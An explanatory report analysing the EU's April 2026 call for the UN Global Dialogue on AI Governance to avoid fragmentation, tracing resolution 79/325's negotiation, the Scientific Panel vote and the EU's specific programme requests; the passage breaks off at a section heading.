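# The EU's call for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance to avoid fragmented rules

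## Why the UN created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance

On 8 April 2026 the European Union (EU) told an informal consultation of the UN General Assembly that a new UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, should "avoid further fragmentation of the international AI governance landscape". In its *EU Statement* (2026), the EU said the meeting is useful because it has a universal mandate and can bring coherence to existing international AI initiatives.

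The Global Dialogue on AI Governance ("the Dialogue") is a yearly UN meeting at which governments discuss how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) with companies, researchers, technical bodies and civil society. All 193 UN member states may attend. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a panel of 40 experts who report to it, and the first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. It also came late, after governments had spent six years building other forums for discussing AI, several of which had produced their own texts.

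### The initiatives that came before

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are non-binding standards on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability, and countries outside the OECD may adhere to them. The G20 group of large economies adopted principles drawn from them, also in 2019. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It is also non-binding, but UNESCO's membership is nearly worldwide. UNESCO has since added a method for governments to assess how ready they are for AI.

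The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Its main product is a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. According to Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly*, the code grew out of a Japanese project in the G7, talks between the United States and the EU, and promises the White House had obtained from leading developers. A wider "Friends Group", which Brookings put at 53 nations in 2024, has endorsed it.

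Only the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, has produced a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It had 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A signature alone does not bind the signatory, and ratifications have come slowly. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page, updated since Albania signed, lists a ratification date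 for the EU but no date of entry into force.

Governments have also met at a series of AI summits, first at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom (2023), then in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Each ended with a political declaration that governments were free to sign or not. Alongside the summits, several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems. The institutes formed an international network in 2024. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

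This is a short selection. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, appended a longer list to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). That list begins with the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024. It also includes an AI cooperation forum between China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and a regional declaration from South East Europe and Türkiye on the use of AI in the media. ITU says the list is not exhaustive.

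### Two kinds of fragmentation

The usual complaint about this state of affairs is "fragmentation", a word that covers two problems. Fragmentation of forums means that many international bodies and initiatives work on the same AI questions with little coordination. Fragmentation of rules means that AI laws and standards differ so much between jurisdictions that meeting one does not help to meet another. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) use the word for both in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. They complain that initiatives have multiplied with little coordination and that incompatible regulatory models raise compliance costs, open loopholes and erode trust.

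Three more terms describe what people want instead of fragmented rules. Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants in two countries. Country A orders the company to keep a record of every ranking for at least six months, and country B for at least a year. The rules differ but are compatible, because a company that keeps its records for a year satisfies both. If country B instead ordered the company to delete the records after three months, the rules would be incompatible, because no single practice could satisfy both.

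Suppose both countries also require a test of the software for bias, and each accepts only a report from its own laboratories. The company can still obey both laws, but it has to pay for two tests that measure much the same thing. If country B decides to accept country A's report, the two systems become interoperable on this point, meaning they work together while each country keeps its own law. Harmonisation would go further and replace the two laws with a single one that sets one period for keeping records and requires one test.

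None of this depends on how many international bodies discuss hiring software. Officials from the two countries might discuss bias testing at the OECD, at an AI summit and at the UN without anyone sharing the results between forums. The forums would then be fragmented even if the countries' laws matched. A single well-attended forum could also leave two clashing laws unchanged. So a demand that the Dialogue "avoid fragmentation" can mean that it should not become one more uncoordinated meeting, or that it should help bring national rules closer together, and a meeting that achieves one of these aims may well fail to achieve the other.

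### What the figure of 118 countries counts

The case for a UN forum rested heavily on *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the body in October 2023, and its members, who sat in a personal capacity, published the report in September 2024. They examined a sample of seven international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries were party to none of them, a figure that has often been cited since.

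The seven were the OECD AI Principles (2019), the G20 AI principles (2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention (2022 to 2024), a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that has since partnered with the OECD), the G7 ministers' statement of 2023, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A country counted as a party only if it had itself endorsed the text; membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough. The sample excluded purely regional initiatives and everything from the UN, including the UNESCO Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024.

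| Number of the seven initiatives a country was party to | Countries |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

The choice of sample affected both the top and the bottom of this table. The seven countries that were party to everything are the G7 members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other country could have matched them, because the sample included a G7 ministers' statement, which only G7 members sign. The count left out the much larger Friends Group of the Hiroshima Process. The 118 countries that were party to none comprised 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states. Europe is nearly absent from that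 list partly because the sample included the Council of Europe's drafting group, in which all the Council's members had a place.

Even so, the sample alone cannot explain such a lopsided regional pattern. Not all the absent countries were minor users of AI, either. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, published a slide on the same count that lists nine of the top 60 AI nations among the 118 absent countries.

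Later commentators often restate the finding more broadly than the count allows. Camelli and de Mooij, for example, write that 118 countries "remain excluded" from existing international AI governance initiatives. The advisory body showed only that these countries had not endorsed any of seven particular texts by 2024. Some of those texts were closed to them, but the advisory body noted that the OECD Principles, the Hiroshima Process and the Council of Europe's convention are open to newcomers. It doubted, however, that enough countries would join quickly enough. The count also left out the Recommendation of UNESCO, to which nearly all of the 118 belong.

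The figure of 118 countries measures absence, which is different from conflict between rules. The advisory body listed it under "representation gaps" and made a separate argument about "coordination gaps", which it feared could split the world into "disconnected and incompatible AI governance regimes". It had fewer figures to support that fear. It noted that technical standards bodies had adopted 117 standards related to AI by mid-2024, but had no global mechanism for coordinating with each other and no agreed definitions of words such as fairness, safety and transparency. Inside the UN, it found 29 documents from various agencies that dealt specifically with AI, none of them binding and with no overall strategy behind them. These findings are good evidence of scattered effort but weaker evidence that national rules had already begun to clash, which the advisory body described mostly as a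 risk. It also granted that small, selective groups are understandable at an early stage, while governments experiment and compete over norms.

Its recommendations included an international scientific panel and a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance, held alongside other UN meetings. Governments would use the dialogue to share good practice, promote common understandings that make their systems more interoperable, discuss the panel's reports, and voluntarily tell each other about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed a state agency.

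### From the Global Digital Compact to a resolution

The member states took up the two main ideas within days. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) without a vote, along with its annex on digital cooperation, the Global Digital Compact. In the Compact they decided to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (here "the Scientific Panel") and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but they did not decide how either would work.

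Settling that took from January to August 2025. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations as co-facilitators. The UN's page *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists three rounds of consultation with governments, a zero draft on 19 March, five readings of that draft and then several revisions. The fifth and last revision is dated 1 August in a document list reposted in *AI governance cooperation* (2025).

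The zero draft, which CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) summarised for civil society groups, proposed holding the first Dialogue in New York as early as September 2025. The Scientific Panel would have two committees, with 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General and 40 advisers elected by the General Assembly. One of the Dialogue's tasks would be to "foster interoperability".

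Business was worried about duplication from the start. In its clause-by-clause comments on the zero draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) noted that the Dialogue was to seek synergies only with AI initiatives at the UN, and it wanted the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI included. It also asked whether the Dialogue would complement or replace the AI summits, and how the Scientific Panel would avoid repeating or contradicting the work of the EU's own scientific panel on AI. ICC raised these questions about fragmented forums a year before the EU's April statement.

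The first revision, of 15 May, added a "Plenary on AI" that would meet twice a year as a subsidiary of the General Assembly, and a committee of 20 that would appoint the Panel's members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Under the revised text, the Dialogue would foster "interoperability and compatibility". In years when it met in New York, its Co-Chairs would also prepare a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt.

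Three weeks later, most of this was gone. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) recorded the removal of the Plenary and the appointment committee. It also recorded that the Dialogue no longer had a mandate to foster anything, which matters a good deal for the EU's later request. In the second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, interoperability and compatibility were together one of six subjects for discussion. They remained a subject for discussion in every later text examined here.

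The draft seems to have satisfied nobody in June. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a non-profit that works on human rights and digital policy, called the second revision a "clear regression" because it gave states more control over appointments and reduced everyone else's role. The Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, said it could not support the draft, for nearly the opposite reason. By Global Partners Digital's account, the bloc wanted member states to have primacy in AI governance, and it wanted institutions that would prioritize helping developing countries with their own AI policies and laws.

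The third revision of the UN General Assembly draft, dated 24 June, partly accommodated the bloc. It detailed the discussion topic on capacity gaps, with references to high-performance computing and skills in developing countries, and added a seventh topic on open-source software, open data and open AI models. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes another addition, an explicit statement that the resolution covers only non-military AI. Global Partners Digital had objected to similar wording earlier, arguing that many AI systems have both civilian and military uses and that a strict limit could exclude them.

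From draft to draft, the negotiators kept changing their minds about whether governments should ever have to agree on a text about AI governance and, if so, what kind.

| Draft | Role of the Dialogue on interoperability | Text for governments to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | Foster it | None |
| First revision, 15 May | Foster it, along with compatibility | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt |
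| Second revision, 4 June | Discuss both | A chapter on AI in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | Discuss both | A separate resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Discuss both | A declaration, after "intergovernmental negotiations" |
| Resolution, 26 August | Discuss both | "Common understandings", after "intergovernmental consultations" |

Under the fourth revision of the UN General Assembly draft, governments would still have negotiated a declaration. The final version has no declaration and replaces the negotiations with consultations, though governments are still supposed to "agree" on something at the end of them.

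### What resolution 79/325 provides

The General Assembly adopted the result on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, without a vote. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, told the Assembly that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" and that nobody should take this for a compromise on its core priorities, above all capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus and, in the UN press service's summary, recalled that the EU had consistently put the independence of the Scientific Panel and the multistakeholder nature of the Dialogue first. ("Multistakeholder" is UN language for involving companies, researchers, technical bodies and civil society as well as governments.)

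Paragraph 4 of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) describes the Dialogue as a platform to discuss international cooperation and to share good practice and lessons learned, and it lists seven topics:

- (a) safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- (b) capacity gaps, meaning what developing countries lack in skills, computing power and access to AI;
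- (c) what AI means for society, the economy, ethics, culture and language, along with its technical implications;
- (d) the interoperability and compatibility of different approaches to governing AI;
- (e) human rights;
- (f) transparency, human oversight of AI and accountability for what it does;
- (g) open-source software, open data and open AI models.

Item 4(d) is the narrow legal basis for everything the EU later asked about coherence between AI rules. It entitles governments to discuss whether their approaches are compatible, but it gives no one the task of making them compatible. The list does not include harmonisation or the exchange of information about AI incidents that the advisory body had proposed.

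The Dialogue is also modest in format and funding. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside another UN event. In 2026 that event was ITU's AI for Good summit, and in 2027 it will be a UN forum on science, technology and innovation in New York. The organisers have to fit a plenary meeting, a segment for high-level government speakers, the presentation of the Scientific Panel's report and discussions of the seven topics into those two days. The resolution has the UN secretariat support the Dialogue within existing resources and encourages voluntary donations. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN allocated no new regular budget.

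Two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. For the first Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Governments do not negotiate the summary's wording, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* guide notes that this gives it less political weight than a text they have agreed to. There were reasons to accept this. ICC had argued in the spring of 2025 that a non-binding outcome would let participants exchange experience freely without arguing over wording, and Global Partners Digital had urged the negotiators to avoid outcomes that states alone negotiate. A summary can also record disagreements that a negotiated text tends to obscure or omit.

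The resolution and all activities of the Dialogue and the Panel cover only non-military AI. Participants who want to discuss autonomous weapons, for example, have to do so elsewhere in the UN.

The Scientific Panel supplies the evidence. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest, which the second revision had only encouraged. The Panel synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel may explain what different testing requirements achieve but may not tell governments which to adopt. It presents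 the report at the Dialogue, and had a preliminary one ready for Geneva. The Panel's two Co-Chairs also take questions and comments from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

Under paragraph 8 of the resolution, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally, drawing on the summaries of earlier Dialogues and on what other stakeholders contribute. These consultations are the only part of the process that can produce a position governments have agreed to, including one on interoperability. The resolution does not define a common understanding or specify what happens if governments cannot reach one.

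The results will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At that review, under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The zero draft had said that a review would take place. The final wording sets no end date but doesn't guarantee that either body will continue. Governments could extend the mandate, rewrite it or end it.

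### The vote on the Scientific Panel

IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* (2025) reported that member states formally launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, during the annual leaders' meeting in New York, and that the Secretary-General opened the call for Panel members. The August consensus lasted until the Assembly had to appoint the Panel's members.

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of 40 names. According to the UN (2026) press service, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members have no recorded position, so the states in favour were a large majority of those who voted and about three fifths of the whole membership.

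The vote concerned only the Panel's members, but the US representative objected to both the Panel and the Dialogue, calling them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the representative's view, the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The claim about regulation is hard to sustain as a description of resolution 79/325, since neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anything. The argument about competence does not depend on regulatory power. A government may hold that the UN is the wrong place even to discuss AI rules, because discussions there create expectations about what states ought to do.

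The United States had not forced a vote on the resolution itself six months earlier, in August. At the same meeting, it did force a vote on a text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, complaining that the cooperation duplicated existing UN efforts.

Uruguay responded on behalf of the Group of 77 and China. Its representative regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter" and recalled the bloc's demand for international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. The choice of forum matters to these countries almost as much as the rules themselves, because many of them had signed none of the texts the advisory body sampled. China, speaking for itself, asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

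Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel, the Republic of Korea and Switzerland. It welcomed the Panel and called on the 40 members to uphold the Panel's scientific excellence and independence, which Cyprus described as essential to the Panel's legitimacy. The UN's summary includes no direct answer from Cyprus to the charge of overreach. The United Kingdom took a similar position and pressed the Panel to publish its working procedures, including how members would handle disagreements.

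Ukraine abstained, although it had joined the EU's statement. Its representative said Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and a possible conflict of interest.

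## What the EU asked for on 8 April 2026

The EU made its appeal in New York at the second informal consultation held by the Co-Chairs of the first Dialogue, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, who wanted comments on a draft programme. At the first consultation, on 13 January, the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) called for a Dialogue with "a strong intergovernmental foundation".

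The Co-Chairs were also collecting written views at the time. They had asked for these in a letter of 18 March, according to *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a reply from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups could respond, and CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input* gives the deadline as 11:59 p.m. New York time on 30 April. The form asked respondents to choose up to four priorities from the seven topics in resolution 79/325, one of which was interoperability. The form came out before the Co-Chairs' draft, according to a joint reply from CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and an international network on free expression and privacy. The draft is dated 1 April, so delegations had a week to study it before they met.

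Informal consultations involve no vote and produce no decision. *The Purpose of Consultations*, a United Nations guide for delegates written mainly about corridor conversations, lists their uses as making a position known, finding out who shares it, persuading others and working out compromises. The Co-Chairs were responsible for deciding the programme, because resolution 79/325 leaves it to them to identify the main topics. If the EU persuaded them, they could move an hour from one kind of session to another, but they could not drop the segment for high-level government speakers, which the resolution requires, or turn the Dialogue into a body that adopts commitments.

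The setting also suited the EU, whose limited rights at the UN matter little in a meeting held only to gather views. The EU is an observer in the General Assembly, although its member states are full members. According to a handbook by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, the EU may speak among the representatives of groups of states, but it may not vote or call for a vote, and nobody may table a draft resolution in its name.

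### The Co-Chairs' draft

The Co-Chairs' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* (United Nations, 2026) groups the resolution's seven topics into four "thematic clusters".

| Cluster | Title in the draft | Topics from paragraph 4 of the resolution | Proposed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI opportunities and implications: societal, cultural and economic dimensions | (c) effects on society, the economy and culture | Day 1, afternoon |
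| 2 | Bridging AI divides: capacity-building, access and digital foundations | (b) capacity gaps; (g) open-source software, data and models | Day 1, afternoon |
| 3 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: responsible and interoperable approaches | (a) safe AI systems; (d) interoperability and compatibility | Day 2, morning |
| 4 | Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights: transparency, accountability and human oversight | (e) human rights; (f) transparency, accountability and oversight | Day 2, morning |

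Interoperability therefore shared a cluster with safety. The Co-Chairs later made the wording more precise, and by late May the United Nations listed the third cluster under the subtitle "interoperability and compatibility of approaches".

Each cluster had one two-hour discussion, which a government and a non-governmental participant would co-chair. The discussions ran two at a time, so a delegation with a single expert could follow only two of the four and would have had to choose between interoperability and human rights.

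The rest of the programme was mostly plenary, with all participants in one room. Leaving out lunch and side events, the 14 hours divided up as follows:

| Type of session | Hours |
|---|---|
| Speeches by high-level government representatives | 2.5 |
| Plenaries for governments and other participants together | 4 |
| Presentation of the Scientific Panel's report | 1 |
| Summary of day one and discussion with other AI governance initiatives | 1.5 |
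| Thematic discussions, two at a time | 4 |
| Opening and closing ceremonies | 1 |

### Forums or rules

The EU centred its objectives on four principles: synergy, universality, inclusivity and the primacy of international law. It did not define them, but the first three are easy to match with the rest of what it said. Synergy corresponds to the request for coherence, universality to the UN's membership, and inclusivity to the call for companies, researchers and civil society to take a real part in the meeting. The EU did not mention international law again, but it mentioned human rights several times, and these are probably the part of international law it had most in mind.

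The EU's main request was that the Dialogue avoid "further fragmentation" of the AI governance landscape and bring coherence to existing international initiatives "in an interoperable and compatible way". *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*, published in The Brussels Times the next day, reported that the EU wanted to avoid "splitting international rules on artificial intelligence into competing systems".

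The newspaper's version fairly summarizes a common worry about AI regulation, but it isn't quite what the EU said. The EU's statement doesn't use the word "rules" or mention uniting them. It also refers to "further" fragmentation, which implies that the landscape is already fragmented, while the newspaper's version suggests that the split has yet to happen.

The EU wanted to make "existing international initiatives on AI" coherent. These include bodies, processes and texts such as the OECD Principles, the Hiroshima Process and the AI summits, so the request fits fragmentation of forums at least as well as fragmentation of rules. The United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept note for the launch of the Dialogue, used the word in much the same sense when it called international cooperation "fragmented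 and siloed". In their draft, the Co-Chairs also hoped to connect efforts already under way and promote coherence "across different processes, where feasible".

The newspaper's reading has some support. "Interoperable and compatible" echoes item 4(d) of the resolution, which concerns approaches to governing AI, and a country's approach normally includes its laws. Later in the statement, the EU listed the compatibility and interoperability of governance approaches among the questions on which the Dialogue might make progress. But it named well over a dozen subjects there, from gender equality to the environment, and gave this one no special weight. The request in the statement's most prominent passage was about initiatives.

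The Dialogue's task depends on which reading one chooses. If the problem is too many uncoordinated forums, a yearly meeting can do a fair amount about it on its own. The Co-Chairs can invite the OECD, the Council of Europe and the summit organisers to explain their work. They can also point out overlaps and avoid writing another set of principles. If this succeeded, fewer officials would duplicate each other's work in different cities. The draft programme included a 90-minute discussion with other initiatives on the second morning for roughly this purpose.

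Bringing the rules themselves closer is harder. Governments would have to compare their legal requirements in detail and then change some of them, or agree to accept each other's tests. They can start discussing this at the UN, but only their own legislatures and regulators can make those decisions. The EU would also have to discuss its own law, the AI Act, which places binding duties on companies that sell or use AI in the EU. Other governments could reasonably ask whether the EU would accept their test results or adjust its requirements to fit theirs. Asking for coherence among international initiatives does not raise that question, and the EU did not mention the AI Act on 8 April. The statement does not show whether the EU chose its wording for that reason.

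The Co-Chairs described the Dialogue in terms closer to the EU's words than to the headline. The two ambassadors spoke to journalists in Geneva on 21 April (United Nations, *Press Briefing*, 2026). Tammsaar described a forum that would connect existing initiatives and create synergies without duplicating them, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Officials in Geneva also stressed that the Dialogue would complement other efforts and not centralise governance, which is hard to reconcile with a project to "unite global rules".

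### Seven requests

Much of the rest of the statement is a description of the kind of meeting the EU hoped for. It suggested framing the Dialogue around how AI can serve the public interest, for instance by helping to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members have set for 2030. It wanted participants to share knowledge in ways that benefit developing countries in particular, though it offered no money for this. It also wanted the Scientific Panel's findings to inform the discussions. Among these general hopes are seven requests specific enough to check against what happened later:

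1. The Dialogue should bring coherence to existing international AI initiatives and avoid further fragmentation.
2. The Co-Chairs should give more time to multistakeholder sessions and less to plenaries.
3. They should end the duplication among the first day's sessions on interoperable approaches.
4. They should give the fourth cluster a new title that puts more weight on a human-centric approach.
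5. They should explain how they would assign heads of delegation to the plenary and thematic sessions.
6. The Dialogue should specifically address child safety and children's rights in the use of AI.
7. The Dialogue should set up a follow-up mechanism that tracks how agreed principles are put into practice.

On the second request, the EU complained that the draft contained more than one day of plenary discussions. Excluding the ceremonies, plenaries took up nine hours, more than the seven in a full day of the programme. But the EU contrasted plenaries with multistakeholder sessions, and the two overlapped. In four of the nine hours, companies, academics and civil society would speak alongside governments, and only two and a half hours were reserved for government speeches. The complaint makes more sense as one about format, since the EU had asked for "participatory and interactive sessions"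 and a practical exchange of experiences, which are difficult to arrange with everyone in one hall.

Thirty-two civil society organisations went further in a letter of 16 April, published as Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked the Co-Chairs to reserve at least half the time for non-governmental participants and to let those participants respond to governments in real time.

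The Group of 77 and China wanted nearly the opposite. In a second *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered at the same meeting as the EU's, the bloc asked for the high-level government segment to be longer and to run as a single session instead of two. If all 193 member states had spoken in the two and a half hours the draft allowed, each would have had about 47 seconds. The bloc also pointed out that many of its delegations are small, so parallel sessions, the obvious way to fit in more interactive discussion, would shut some of them out. The two demands were partly compatible, because the bloc also wanted more time for the thematic discussions on day two. To make room, it suggested dropping that day's opening recap, which shared a slot with the discussion among AI governance initiatives, the session closest to the EU's first request.

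The EU asked to change the Co-Chairs' proposed title for the fourth cluster, which began with "Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights" and went on to transparency, accountability and human oversight. The EU wanted "Respect for human rights" followed by a "responsible, accountable, transparent and human-centric approach to the lifecycle of AI". The EU often uses "human-centric" for the view that AI should serve people and respect their rights, and "lifecycle" covers a system from its design to its retirement. The EU said the change reinforced the title, but its version dropped the references to protecting and promoting human rights, both of which are in the resolution. It also dropped human oversight, which the EU wanted at the centre of the approach elsewhere in the same statement.

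The question about heads of delegation was partly about logistics. The first day had two slots for government speeches, and ministers might also speak in later plenaries or thematic sessions. A government needs to know where its minister can speak before it decides whom to send. The Group of 77 and China asked a similar question about how delegations would register to speak.

The sixth request concerned children, whom the draft did not mention. The EU did not ask for a separate cluster or session on child safety, so the Co-Chairs could have met the request within the discussion on human rights or the one on safe AI.

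### What the EU repeated and what it added

When the UN launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, spoke for the European Union (2025). She asked for the broad involvement of UN bodies "to ensure coherence and prevent duplication of efforts", for example in organising the Dialogue and supporting the Scientific Panel. By April the EU had widened its request for coherence from UN bodies to the whole field of international initiatives. The September speech also supports reading the April appeal as being about forums, because Braže linked coherence to duplicated effort and did not mention conflicting laws.

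The EU spoke again later in April at a consultation in Geneva that ITU and Switzerland organised. In its statement, *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the EU said that delegations had "already" discussed the structure in New York and promised a written submission by the end of the month, so the meeting took place between 8 and 30 April. It was most likely on or very close to 21 April, because the EU's representative thanked the Co-Chairs in person and they gave their Geneva press briefing that day.

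| Point | 25 September 2025 | 8 April 2026 | Geneva, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Among UN bodies | Among international AI initiatives | As on 8 April |
| Further fragmentation | Absent | Main concern | As on 8 April |
| Interoperability and compatibility | Absent | Included | As on 8 April |
| Multistakeholder discussion | Included | Included, with a request for more time | Included, without details |
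| Duplicate sessions, fourth title, heads of delegation | Absent | Included | Mentioned only as "detailed requests" |
| Child safety | Absent | Included | As on 8 April |
| Follow-up mechanism | Absent | Included | As on 8 April |
| The EU's AI Act | Offered as experience to share | Absent | Absent |

Nearly all the Geneva text is the same as the 8 April text. The EU could not have complained about the timetable in its September speech, because there was no timetable yet, but it could have raised fragmentation, child safety or follow-up. These three issues were new in April, and the EU thought them important enough to repeat word for word in Geneva.

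### Coherence with less time for interoperability

The EU's third request seems at first to conflict with its main one, which was for coherence "in an interoperable and compatible way". The EU objected that the draft had duplicate sessions on interoperable approaches, and asked why the Co-Chairs had put one of the four clusters "above the others in such a way".

Three sessions on day one shared the main title "Advancing inclusive and interoperable AI governance approaches". They added up to three and a half hours, nearly as much as all the slots for thematic discussion. Their descriptions were much less specific than the title. In two of the sessions, ministers and other senior officials would set out their priorities for international cooperation on AI. In the third, governments and other participants would present experiences, new initiatives and possible partnerships. A minister could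 have spoken about data centres or school curricula in any of them and still fit the description, so the title would have added very little discussion of interoperability.

The EU objected mainly to a label and to what it implied about the rank of the clusters. The complaint was reasonable, since EU governments cared at least as much about human rights, the subject of the fourth cluster. In May the EU itself called interoperability one of the Dialogue's main objectives, which suggests that it had not lost interest in the subject.

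A more awkward problem is that the EU's second request, for less plenary time, could undercut its first, for coherence among initiatives. The session most likely to produce that coherence was a plenary on the second morning, where representatives of other AI governance processes would discuss how their work fits together. The EU welcomed the draft's overall structure but did not ask for this session to be protected, and the Group of 77 and China had just proposed cutting part of it. The EU could have asked the Co-Chairs to lengthen the session or invite particular organisations to it. Without some such proposal, its first request had no definite place in the draft programme.

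### Tracking commitments that nobody would adopt

In its closing paragraphs, the EU called for "a clear follow-up mechanism" to track whether agreed principles are carried out, so that human rights commitments "made in Geneva" would lead to measurable accountability at national level. This is the most ambitious of the seven requests, and The Brussels Times left it out of its report.

However, governments were not going to agree on any principles in Geneva. The only planned outcome was the Co-Chairs' summary, which is not binding, and the "common understandings" were not due until 2027. The resolution also does not assign anyone to monitor what governments do afterwards.

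The EU might have meant a few things. Governments and companies could announce voluntary pledges in Geneva, and the draft had set aside time for new initiatives and announcements. The UN secretariat could publish a list of the pledges and ask about progress a year later. That would be cheap and would probably need no new mandate, but it would hold to account only those who had made pledges.

If the EU instead meant states' existing duties under human rights treaties, those commitments are real, but states would not be making them in Geneva. UN expert committees already review how states carry out the main human rights treaties. A second review at the Dialogue would risk duplicating their work, and the EU would then have helped create the kind of fragmentation it had warned against.

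In their letter of 16 April, the 32 civil society organisations asked for a more modest form of follow-up. They wanted published reports explaining how the organisers had dealt with each contribution and where participants agreed or disagreed. They also wanted recommendations on which other bodies, inside or outside the UN, could take up the disagreements. Such reports would track the discussion and not governments' conduct at home, but the Co-Chairs could have produced them under their existing powers.

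## The EU's fuller proposals of May and June 2026

In April the EU twice promised the Co-Chairs a written submission by the end of the month, but it is unclear whether it sent one. An EU text would normally appear on the United Nations' page for submissions on the Dialogue's website. No copy has turned up elsewhere, and the EU did not mention a submission in its statements of 14 May and 19 June. Those two statements are therefore the best record of what it wanted after April.

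The deadline for submissions may have been extended by a week. CADE gave it as 30 April, and the Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) carries that date. But three submissions are dated 7 May: the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Rights Coalition's (2026), and a joint one from CCG and GNI. No notice of an extension has surfaced, and the organisers may instead have accepted late submissions.

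If the EU used the UN's form, it had little room for detail, with at most 300 words to say which outcomes would make the first Dialogue a success. The Global South Alliance answered that question with agreed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that everyone would treat as unacceptable. The OECD (2026) gave the answer closest to the EU's April position, offering to help promote the interoperability and compatibility of AI governance.

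### Compatible rules on a binding base

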